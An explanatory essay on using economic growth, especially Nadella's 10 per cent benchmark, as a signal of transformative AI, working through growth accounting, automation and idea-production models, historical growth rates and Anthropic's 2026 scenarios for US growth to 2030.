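# Forecasting transformative AI: 10 per cent economic growth as a signal, and the evidence for near-term dates

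## What is transformative AI, and where does the 10 per cent figure come from?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The definition does not specify what kind of system would have this effect, so forecasting or recognising transformative AI requires an observable sign. The usual choice is economic growth. Rich countries' economies now grow by about 2 per cent a year, and writers on AI have proposed thresholds between 10 and 30 per cent. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made the 10 per cent figure well known in February 2025, when he proposed it as the real test of whether AI had delivered its promised benefits.

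### The definition and its neighbours

The term "transformative AI" dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was preparing to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. Under the looser one, AI is transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

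The more detailed definition lists several ways to qualify. AI systems might be able to do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that later drives such a transition. They might be able to perform the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, at roughly what it costs to employ people. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons might itself be the main cause of the transition. Karnofsky pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other. This matters for dates because the looser definition requires the world to have changed, whereas the tests about scientists and jobs concern only what AI systems can do. A system could in principle pass the jobs test while the economy carried on much as before.

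The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers only to ability. It means AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though definitions differ in how much ability they require. In 2016 Karnofsky used Wikipedia's wording, a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human being can. Open Philanthropy, in later work on how quickly AI might take over cognitive labour, wrote of AI performing nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. *The Economist*, in an article that Mint republished, required only that the system outperform most people at most desk jobs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI", which he also defines by ability, as a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks.

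Transformative AI is mostly a looser category than AGI. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might be transformative without being AGI, because it could speed up technology enormously and still be poor at much else that people do. A general system might also fail to be transformative, at least for a time, if it were too expensive to run or the law kept it out of most workplaces. The new term was partly meant to avoid an unproductive argument. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes that the older vocabulary, including AGI, directs concern towards systems that are human-like or very general. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, recalled in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that people would object that a machine might have no feelings or be unable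 to love. Defining the term by the AI's effects makes such objections irrelevant. The definition also requires far larger effects than people usually mean by "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution", and Open Philanthropy published a separate note to say so.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Forecasters quantify transformative AI using gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Real GDP growth is the yearly percentage change in that output after removing inflation. If every price rises by 3 per cent but output stays the same, real growth is zero. Subtracting population growth from real GDP growth gives approximately the growth per person, which is a better guide to living standards.

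Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses "frontier" to mean the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest output per person. Output per person at the frontier has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900. World output has grown faster, at around 3 per cent, because it also reflects population growth and catch-up growth in poorer countries. Total US output grew by 2.1 per cent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis in *Gross domestic product (GDP)*.

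Growth compounds, so differences in the growth rate that look small lead to large differences in output over time. If output grows at a yearly rate *g*, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. That is 35 years at 2 per cent, 7.3 years at 10 per cent and 2.6 years at 30 per cent. Over 18 years, an economy would grow to about 1.4 times its original size at 2 per cent a year and 5.6 times at 10 per cent.

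### Who proposed which threshold

The higher thresholds came first. Cotra told Filan that she took transformative AI to mean software that makes growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25. That is growth of 32 per cent a year. Davidson, then her colleague, reports that Cotra's draft report defines it as world growth of 20 to 30 per cent. The figures differ a little because both express a roughly tenfold increase in growth, which nobody derived from a model of what AI would do.

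Davidson wrote about "explosive growth", which he defined as growth of more than 30 per cent a year for the whole world. He wanted to check whether economics gave good reason to dismiss forecasts like Cotra's. In the long-run data he used, world growth first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. Each tenfold step took far less time than the one before it, and another would bring growth to 30 per cent. Davidson calls this extrapolation naive, and an obvious objection is that a tenfold increase is small in absolute terms when growth starts near zero. The step from 0.3 to 3 per cent added 2.7 percentage points, whereas the step from 3 to 30 would add 27. The historical pattern is not enough to establish whether any mechanism could produce such an increase, which is a question for growth theory.

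In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) kept the 30 per cent threshold but required world output in a given year to exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries, since an economy rebuilding after a disaster can grow very fast without producing more than it did before. A more recent working paper from Anthropic's research institute, by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), uses "transformative" for a scenario with 15 per cent growth, so usage has not settled.

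Nadella reached his figure differently. In the February 2025 podcast episode *Satya Nadella*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him what Microsoft would do with ten times its current AI revenue. Nadella replied that if intelligence were about to become abundant, the first thing to look for was GDP growth, and he dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He argued that people who compared AI to the Industrial Revolution should be able to show growth on that scale.

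Nadella's numbers were loose. He mentioned 10, 7 and 5 per cent in quick succession, along with the words "developed world" and "inflation-adjusted", and finished with the whole world growing at 10 per cent. TechRadar, in *Satya Nadella says AI is yet to have its Excel moment*, punctuated the remark so that the inflation-adjusted benchmark became 5 per cent rather than 10. He was clearer the following month in a talk to a Seattle venture capital firm, transcribed in Madrona's *AI, Ambition, and a $3 Trillion Vision* (2025), where he said that AGI would have arrived when the developed world was growing at 10 per cent. Most people quote this version. It uses an economic effect to test for an ability, so his benchmark fits transformative AI better than it fits AGI.

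Nadella also misstated the starting point. He told Patel that the developed world grows at about 2 per cent, or roughly zero after inflation, but the 2 per cent is already adjusted for inflation. A rich economy would have to grow about five times as fast as it does now to reach 10 per cent.

Nadella's argument to Madrona was about investment. A company that spends $100 billion on data centres and wants to earn $100 billion a year from them must create several times that value for its customers, and he did not think this could happen without broad economic growth. This is a sensible reason to watch GDP, but it does not lead to the 10 per cent figure. If customers gained five times the $100 billion, their gain would equal half of one per cent of a world economy of about $100 trillion, the round figure Patel used. Growth of 10 per cent would add $10 trillion in a single year.

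### Was 10 per cent the peak of the Industrial Revolution?

Nadella justified the number by telling Madrona that 10 per cent "may have been the peak" of the Industrial Revolution. Growth was far lower than that, at 0.5 per cent a year worldwide between 1700 and 1820 and 1.9 per cent by the end of the nineteenth century, according to the estimates in the article that Mint republished.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after ten years, starting from 100 | Where the rate appears |
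|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 101 | World average over the 17 centuries before 1700 |
| 0.5% | 139 years | 105 | World, 1700–1820 |
| 1.9% | 37 years | 121 | World, end of the nineteenth century |
| 2.8% | 25 years | 132 | World average, twentieth century |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 259 | Nadella's benchmark |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 | The usual threshold for explosive growth |

Britain, where industry began, grew faster than the world average, but the usual estimates of its growth in the early nineteenth century are only about 2 per cent a year. The Industrial Revolution changed the world because modest growth continued for generations in places where output per person had barely changed for centuries.

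A more generous reading takes the benchmark to mean an acceleration of the same proportion as the one at the start of the Industrial Revolution. World growth then rose fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, and five times today's 2 per cent is 10 per cent. Nadella did not put it like that, and the complaint about ratios applies here too, since the early rise was less than half a percentage point and the new one would be eight points. Still, this is probably the best defence of the number. A rich economy growing at 10 per cent would be changing much faster than any economy did in the nineteenth century, so the benchmark is, if anything, too demanding.

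### Economies that have grown this fast

Japan's economy grew by nearly 10 per cent a year on average from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and China's did the same for about three decades after 1980. Both countries started out poorer than the leading economies, so they could grow by buying machines that others had invented, copying methods that already worked and moving millions of people from farms into factories. These gains shrink as a country catches up. Japan slowed sharply after 1973, and China's official growth rate had fallen to about 5 per cent by the mid-2020s.

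The American cases are more instructive because the United States was already at the frontier. DBnomics' *Gross domestic product* reproduces the Bureau of Economic Analysis's annual figures, which begin with growth in 1930. Growth exceeds 10 per cent in only five years. It was 10.8 per cent in 1934, 8.9 per cent in 1935 and 12.9 per cent in 1936, and then 17.7, 18.9 and 17.0 per cent in 1941, 1942 and 1943.

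The boom of the 1930s was a recovery. US output, measured in 2017 dollars, fell from $1,191 billion in 1929 to $877 billion in 1933, a loss of 26 per cent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* series. Growth then averaged almost 11 per cent for three years, which brought output to $1,195 billion in 1936, a third of one per cent above its 1929 level. Neither 1934 nor 1936 would count under the rule that Erdil and Besiroglu apply to the world if it were applied to the United States with a threshold of 10 per cent instead of 30.

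The war years would have counted, since output in 1943 was 64 per cent higher than in 1940 and each of the three years set a new record by a wide margin. But the government was buying ships, aircraft and ammunition for a war, and the economy still had unemployed workers to draw on. Output fell by 11.6 per cent in 1946 and did not return to its 1944 level until 1951. The highest growth in any year since the war is 8.7 per cent, in 1950.

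No large frontier economy has grown by 10 per cent a year in peacetime, above all its previous levels of output, for several years running. Recent American growth is far lower, though individual quarters can look dramatic. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), put growth in July to September 2026 at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, up from 2.2 per cent in the previous quarter. An annual rate is what a year's growth would be if the quarter's pace continued; actual output rose by about 1.1 per cent over the three months. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the annual rate was just 0.2 per cent at the end of 2025.

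### Capability, diffusion and measured growth

A forecast that transformative AI will arrive by some year can refer to different events. The forecaster may mean capability, when an AI system can do the work; diffusion, when firms and public bodies use it for that work on a large scale; or measured growth, when the additional output appears in the national accounts.

Cotra's forecast shows how easily these are confused. She defines transformative AI by growth, but the date she estimates is for capability. She told Filan that her proxy was the time when someone could afford the computation to train a single model that *would* transform the economy if people deployed copies of it everywhere. She acknowledged that this date could be too late, because several specialised models might together do the job sooner, or too early, because the computation might be affordable before the necessary data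 and training environments existed. Open Philanthropy later used milestones of the form "AI could readily automate" a given share of cognitive tasks. These require both a capable system and enough computing power to run it in place of every worker concerned, but they don't require employers to have replaced anyone.

Diffusion takes longer because organisations have to change how they work. Nadella told Patel that multinational companies once prepared forecasts by fax and interoffice memo. Emailed spreadsheets replaced that whole procedure, and he expects AI to require a similar reorganisation of office work. He also sees a legal obstacle. According to TechRadar, he said that nobody can deploy such systems until a human accepts liability for them.

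National accounts would be the last evidence of transformative AI to appear. The bureau's second estimate for the summer of 2026 came out on 25 November, and it would take several years of figures to show that growth was sustained. Nadella's benchmark is therefore hard to meet through publicity, as he intended, but it is also a late signal. The systems responsible might be several years old by the time rich countries met it. Someone can therefore expect AI capable of most jobs in 2028 and growth of 10 per cent in 2035, or never, without contradiction.

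## How could AI make an economy grow by 10 per cent a year?

Output can grow because an economy uses more labour, because it uses more capital (machines, buildings, computers and software), or because it gets more out of the labour and capital it has. Economists separate these contributions by growth accounting:

output growth = TFP growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth)

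Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Better technology and better organisation raise it. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest. The shares serve as weights because the income an input earns is a rough guide to how much output would rise if the economy had slightly more of that input.

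In the United States, very roughly, TFP grows by 1 per cent a year, capital by 2 per cent and labour by a third of one per cent. With a capital share of 0.4 and a labour share of 0.6, output growth is 1.0 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.33, or 2 per cent.

Growth of 10 per cent would require much faster TFP growth, but faster capital growth would supply part of the increase. If an economy invests a steady fraction of its output, its capital eventually grows about as fast as its output, which here means 10 per cent a year. Capital would then contribute 4 percentage points and labour still 0.2, leaving 5.8 per cent a year for TFP, nearly six times its present rate. If AI also shifts income from workers to the owners of machines and the capital share rises to 0.6, the required TFP growth falls to about 3.9 per cent.

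AI systems that do people's jobs could also count as additional labour. With TFP growth unchanged at 1 per cent, labour would have to grow by 8.3 per cent a year. For a US labour force of about 165 million, that means adding the equivalent of 14 million workers in the first year and more each year after that.

| Case | TFP growth | From capital | From labour | Output growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
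| United States now | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Faster TFP, capital share 0.4 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Faster TFP, capital share 0.6 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| AI workers counted as labour | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 10 |

The accounting holds by definition, so it cannot explain why any of these terms would rise. Economists study that with models in which AI takes over existing tasks, adds to the workforce or does research.

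### Automating many tasks quickly

Automation can produce a level effect, a one-time rise in output that speeds growth only while it is taking place. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate its possible size with a deliberately simple model. An economy consists of many tasks, and AI makes some of them so cheap that their supply is practically unlimited. People and other resources then move to the fraction *f* of tasks that AI cannot do cheaply. Output rises by a factor of

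(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, the scarce tasks limit output. At σ = 0, where tasks cannot replace one another at all, leaving a tenth of tasks to people raises output tenfold, because ten times as much effort goes into each of them. At σ = 0.5 the rise is a hundredfold. The estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu cite for the US economy run from 0.45 to 0.87, but those describe substitution between capital and labour, which may differ from substitution between the tasks that AI can and cannot do.

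Much less automation would be enough for a decade of 10 per cent growth. Output would reach 2.59 times its starting level, compared with 1.22 times at 2 per cent growth, so the level effect has to supply a factor of about 2.1. At σ = 0.5, automating slightly less than a third of all tasks would be enough. Growth would then fall back unless automation continued.

If AI took over 1 per cent of the original tasks every year, with σ still at 0.5, it would add about 2 percentage points to growth at the start, 4 when half the tasks remained and 10 when a fifth remained. The effect grows because the remaining tasks are the bottleneck, and each task automated later is a larger share of them. A steady rate of automation could therefore raise GDP growth only modestly for decades and then produce very fast growth.

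All these figures assume practically unlimited AI input on the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in 2023 that the world's stock of computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, which is far from unlimited. If AI never supplied more than nine times the existing input to any task, even full automation would raise output only tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu also have no good evidence for the value of *f*, and the gain might be spread over too many years to produce fast growth in any one year. They consider this argument less robust than their other two.

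### Labour that firms can build

Investment can produce more machines but not more workers, so as machines accumulate, each worker has more of them to operate and each new machine adds less to output than the last. Because of these diminishing returns, investment alone cannot sustain growth in most economic models. AI that could do workers' jobs would remove this constraint, because investment could then increase labour and capital together.

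The arithmetic is short. Count the chips and robots that do human work as part of capital, *K*, and suppose that doubling all of it doubles output. Output is then *bK*, where *b* is output per unit of capital. Each year the economy saves and invests a fraction *s* of its output, while a fraction δ of its capital wears out, so capital changes by *sbK* − δ*K*. Dividing by *K* gives

growth = *s* × *b* − δ

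With 25 per cent saving and 5 per cent depreciation, growth of 10 per cent requires *b* to be (0.10 + 0.05) ÷ 0.25, or 0.60. The US figure is now about 0.29, which gives growth of 2.3 per cent. Buildable labour would keep *b* from falling as capital accumulates, but output per unit of capital would also have to double. If *b* stayed at its present value, the economy would have to save 52 per cent of its output to grow by 10 per cent.

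The value of *b* would depend largely on the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate this from Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. At 2023 hardware prices, that much computation costs about $15,000 per worker. In their model, which has no technological progress and gives labour a weight of 0.7 in production, output could then grow by 30 per cent a year with a saving rate of only 20 per cent. With Carlsmith's higher estimate of 10^16 operations per second, each worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced to grow that fast.

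Those two costs imply an output per unit of capital, *b*, of about 1.5 and 0.3. Growth of 10 per cent requires a *b* of 0.60, which corresponds to a cost of about $56,000 per worker. So a tenfold uncertainty about the brain's computation spans everything from explosive growth to roughly today's rate. However, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the price of hardware halves about every 2.5 years, and at that rate the cost would fall from $150,000 to $56,000 in less than four years.

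Several omissions make this calculation too favourable. It leaves out robots, although an industrial welding robot cost around $100,000 when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote, and it ignores the effect of enormous demand on chip prices. The model also treats depreciation as negligible, although the hardware estimate assumes that a chip runs for three years, which implies losing about a third of the stock annually. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that depreciation of 30 per cent would double the saving rate needed for 30 per cent growth, to 40 per cent. With that depreciation and the cheaper AI worker, 10 per cent growth would require a saving rate of about 27 per cent, which is still within historical experience.

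It is also unclear what the extra AI workers would produce. Twice as many people might double output by making and consuming twice as many of the same goods. AI workers would not consume in the same way, so growth would have to mean more or better goods for the existing population. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder if AI cannot speed up research. But they reply that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people would multiply output enormously without new technology, if the resources were available.

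Even with these qualifications, the idea that buildable labour would speed up growth has unusually broad support in growth theory. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing economic models of AI, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if research stayed as it is. It would also lower the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers. Wages are harder to predict because total income would be much larger while workers' share of it would be much smaller.

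### AI that produces ideas

AI could also raise TFP by doing research. A new design differs from a machine in that any number of factories can use it at once, so the value of an idea grows with the economy that uses it. The standard way to model this is semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a plain account of its central equation. With *A* for the level of technology and *R* for the amount of research effort, it is

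yearly increase in *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where *c* is a constant for the productivity of research. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The positive number β represents the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, *cR*^λ ÷ *A*^β, which falls as technology improves unless research effort increases.

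Ideas get harder to find because each can be discovered only once and researchers tend to find the easier ones first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two examples from AI research: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Both brought large gains that cannot be repeated.

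For technology to grow at a constant rate, its growth rate must equal λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. The ratio λ/β, written *r*, measures the return to research. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of about 0.32 for TFP in the US economy, taken from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, keeping TFP growth at 1 per cent a year requires research effort to grow by about 3 per cent a year. The 5.8 per cent TFP growth in the growth accounting above would require 18 per cent, which means doubling research effort roughly every four years. With the higher capital share, research effort would have to grow by 12 per cent a year.

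No country could train human researchers at that pace for long. Davidson expects that as population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly, and so will output per person. AI researchers, however, could multiply as fast as companies built chips and improved the software that runs on them.

Not all economists accept that ideas get harder to find across the whole economy. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that the evidence from Bloom and colleagues also fits an explanation in which any one product gets harder to improve over time, but entrepreneurs can move to new products with plenty of room for improvement. The post's author worries that people who study AI and growth have relied too heavily on Jones's theory. The figure of 0.32 is best treated as an estimate within that theory.

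### When does automated research make growth accelerate without limit?

Research effort that grows by 18 per cent a year would support fast but steady economic growth. Growth would accelerate only if better technology increased research effort enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. That depends on which inputs better technology can increase.

Suppose first that AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips is fixed. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so research effort becomes *C* × *A*, where *C* is the amount of computing power. When Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation, the exponent on *A* becomes 1 + λ − β. Technology then grows faster than exponentially if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is above one. The economy-wide figure of 0.32 is far below one, but software might yield higher returns than the whole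 economy. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test, which compares past growth in the quality of algorithms with growth in research inputs. If quality grew faster than inputs, that suggests *r* is above one.

Tadepalli thinks this test is incomplete because it implies that enough copies of a weak researcher could replace an excellent one. His model has separate conditions for efficiency (the research output AI gets from each unit of computing power) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit progress, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed amount of computing power across more and more tasks. The returns to efficiency and capability must each exceed one for progress to keep accelerating.

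Tadepalli calibrates the model on recent AI progress and estimates the return on capability at 3.45 and the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations, which is weak evidence either way. The result applies only to AI progress, since the model does not include the wider economy. The model also assumes no shortage of computing power for training models or running experiments.

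Now let research draw on the whole economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2018 that automated research could raise growth or even produce a singularity, a point in time at which output in the model becomes infinite. In a simple version, machines do all the research, people still do their share of production, and a constant fraction of output pays for research and new capital. Higher output then buys more research, which raises output again. Growth accelerates without limit if

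*r* + capital share > 1

With *r* at 0.32 and a capital share of 0.4, the total is 0.72, so growth does not accelerate indefinitely. Once AI can also do the work in production, investment can increase every input. If doubling every input doubles output, the 0.4 becomes 1, the total rises to 1.32, and growth accelerates. This is consistent with Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automating research alone may not transform growth, although it would speed up a transformation that automated production had begun.

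Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the analysis to an economy with several kinds of research. Progress in one field can make research in another more productive. Better chips, for example, help to develop better software. Higher output also finances more research of every kind. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so a loop that is too weak on its own can still contribute.

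In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of research in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. They calibrated it to trends in AI progress, so the timing depends on those trends continuing. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, a non-technical essay based on related work by two of the same economists, puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration in AI progress by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production.

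Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes output would become infinite, and treats a singularity as a sign that the equations must stop applying at some earlier time. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity. It reaches one only if the time needed to go round the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. Chip factories take a long time to build, so a loop that includes them has less room to speed up than one confined to software.

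Growth could still take decades to reach 10 per cent after the condition for acceleration is met. In the formula for buildable labour, output per unit of capital has to double first. General TFP growth of 1 per cent a year would take more than 70 years to double it, but cheaper AI workers could do so in a few years, as the hardware calculation shows. Ideas about chips and AI software therefore contribute far more to near-term growth than an average idea does.

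Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research will never account for most of AI's economic value. A researcher's job requires more than reasoning, such as acting independently and keeping track of long projects. AI that could do the entire job could probably do most other jobs too, and those jobs are worth more in total. If this is right, 10 per cent growth would come more from AI doing jobs across the economy than from AI doing research, at least at first.

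### Davidson's argument from history

Davidson's main reason for taking explosive growth seriously is an account of why growth accelerated in the past and then stopped accelerating. It has four steps:

1. Over the past 10,000 years, world growth increased greatly.
2. A feedback loop can explain the increase. New ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas.
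3. Around 1880 the loop broke, because people in richer societies began to have fewer children, and growth at the frontier soon stopped rising.
4. AI that substitutes very well for human labour, in research as well as production, would restore the loop, with higher output paying for more AI systems instead of supporting more people.

Davidson concludes that we should expect faster-than-exponential growth by default once such AI exists. The explanation in step 2 has some independent support. Ord describes 1993 work by the economist Michael Kremer, which found that growth over the very long run was roughly proportional to population size. But the early data are poor, and other economists give institutions a larger role than population in long-run growth. The argument depends most on AI at step 4. Systems that were excellent at research but could not replace labour in production would restore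 only part of the loop.

The comparison also understates how different the new loop would be. People take decades to raise and educate. In the version of Jones's model that Erdil and Besiroglu work through, long-run output grows about 1.5 times as fast as the population, so human reproduction limits how fast an economy can grow. Human reproduction doesn't limit the number of AI systems, but they do need chips, electricity and sometimes robots.

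Davidson offers two further arguments for readers who distrust this history. First, the many growth models that economists designed to explain the steady growth of the past century typically produce explosive growth too if capital can replace labour very effectively. Second, even someone who trusts none of the models knows that growth has risen greatly before, so it is unreasonable to rule out another rise.

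### Erdil and Besiroglu's argument from increasing returns

Erdil and Besiroglu's strongest argument begins with replication. Doubling every factory, worker and machine should double output, even with no new ideas. If AI could substitute for workers, investors could buy the extra labour as well as the extra machines. Some of the additional output would also pay for research, which raises the output of every factory at once. Doubling investment would then more than double output, known as increasing returns to scale, and growth would accelerate.

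Copying everything might not be possible, because some inputs, such as land, are hard to increase through investment. Growth can still accelerate if *r* + *d* > 1, where *d* measures how strongly output responds to the inputs that investment can increase. If *d* = 1, doubling those inputs doubles output. With the estimate of 0.32 for *r*, *d* must be above 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu think that existing measurements put *d* well above that, but those measurements come from economies in which people do most of the work. An economy with abundant AI labour could run short of things that are not scarce now. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that a period of acceleration might be brief and end before growth reached 30 per cent.

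These authors' probabilities are for growth of 30 per cent a year and are conditional on certain kinds of AI arriving. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the chance of such explosive growth this century at 30 per cent, given sufficiently advanced AI. They themselves consider it "about as likely as not", which they define as a probability between 33 and 66 per cent, if AGI arrives this century. They judge that none of nine objections, including scarce tasks and regulation, is decisive, and they consider any estimate below 20 per cent unreasonably low.

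Their introduction makes the stronger claim that there is about an even chance of both widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century. This joint probability can be close to the conditional estimate only if widespread automation is itself very likely. Growth of 10 per cent is a lower threshold than 30 per cent, so its probability should be higher on the same assumptions, but neither work estimates it. Both works' probabilities cover the period to 2100, so they are not evidence that fast growth will come in the next few years.

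## What would have to happen for growth to reach 10 per cent by 2030?

Using a theory of fast growth to forecast a date requires assumptions about how quickly AI improves and how quickly people adopt it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) makes such assumptions for the United States up to the start of 2030. Growth passes 10 per cent only in the most extreme of its three scenarios, which are labelled modest, substantial and extreme.

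The model comes from an interested party. Its authors wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which sells the AI system Claude, and they used Claude as a research and writing assistant. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Eighteen economists commented on a draft, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Ben Moll, Emi Nakamura and David Romer, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Anthropic's web page about the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, reports that some of them considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

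### The five inputs

The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and counts each contract review separately, since one firm may use AI for it while another does not. Tasks count in proportion to the pay they earned before AI. AI can affect only the cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 per cent of US workers. Five inputs define a scenario:

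- *m* is the share of all paid tasks that AI can affect.
- *d* is the share of that work that people or firms actually do with AI.
- *a* is the gain on work done with AI, measured as a logarithm. A value of 0.80 means that the same spending produces *e*^0.80, or 2.2, times as much.
- The automation share is the fraction of this work that AI does alone, instead of helping a worker.
- The last input is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task automated.

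All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with *m* at 0.14, based on records of how people use Claude, and *d* at 0.10, based loosely on a Census Bureau survey of firms. AI was therefore doing about 1.4 per cent of paid work. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (*m*) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Share of those done with AI (*d*) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
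| Gain per task (*a*) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of paid work that AI does in 2030, which is 4, 12 or 30 per cent. Most of the disagreement over AI and growth is about numbers like these. According to Mint's *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?*, Acemoglu estimates that AI will add no more than 1 or 2 per cent to world output over a decade because he assumes that it can do only about 5 per cent of tasks more cheaply than workers. The modest scenario uses similar inputs and gives a similar result.

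### How the extreme inputs produce 15 per cent growth

The gain in TFP is approximately

TFP gain ≈ labour share × *m* × *d* × *a*

In the extreme scenario, *m* × *d* × *a* is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80, or 0.24. Paid work accounts for 60 per cent of the economy's income, so the TFP gain is 0.6 × 0.24, or 0.144, which corresponds to about 15 per cent. The model's exact result is lower, at 13.4 per cent, because people spend a smaller share of their money on tasks that AI has made cheap, so further savings on those tasks matter less.

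The automation share does not appear in the formula. A saving of a given size raises productivity equally whether AI replaces the worker or helps them. But automation also increases demand for capital, since computers must do the work that people did. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 per cent larger than it would be without AI. Measured in logarithms, so that the contributions add up, GDP is 0.28 above the path without AI. Extra capital adds about 0.21 and TFP about 0.13, while higher unemployment subtracts about 0.05.

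Workers as a group gain almost nothing, because total income rises by 32 per cent but their share of it falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Compared with what it would have been without AI, pay is 11.5 per cent lower in cognitive occupations and 34 per cent higher in other occupations, where workers have become relatively scarce. Nearly 18 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

The US economy grew by 17 to 19 per cent a year from 1941 to 1943, so the 15.4 per cent growth that Korinek and colleagues call "unprecedented" is unprecedented only in peacetime. They measure growth as a change in logarithms, and their figure is equivalent to an ordinary growth rate of 16.7 per cent, which is still below the wartime rates.

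### When growth would pass 10 per cent

In the model, *m* and *d* follow logistic curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off near a ceiling. The ceiling is 0.624 for *m*, which represents all cognitive work, and 1 for *d*. The gain *a* rises in a straight line. Two points and a ceiling determine each logistic curve, so the inputs can be calculated for any date.

| Extreme scenario, start of year | *m* | *d* | Paid work done by AI | *m* × *d* × *a* | GDP compared with no AI | Growth over the previous year |
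|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 2.6% | 0.013 | about +2% | about 3% |
| 2028 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 7.5% | 0.045 | about +6% | about 6% |
| 2029 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 17% | 0.12 | about +16% | 10–11% |
| 2030 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 30% | 0.24 | +32% | 15.4% |

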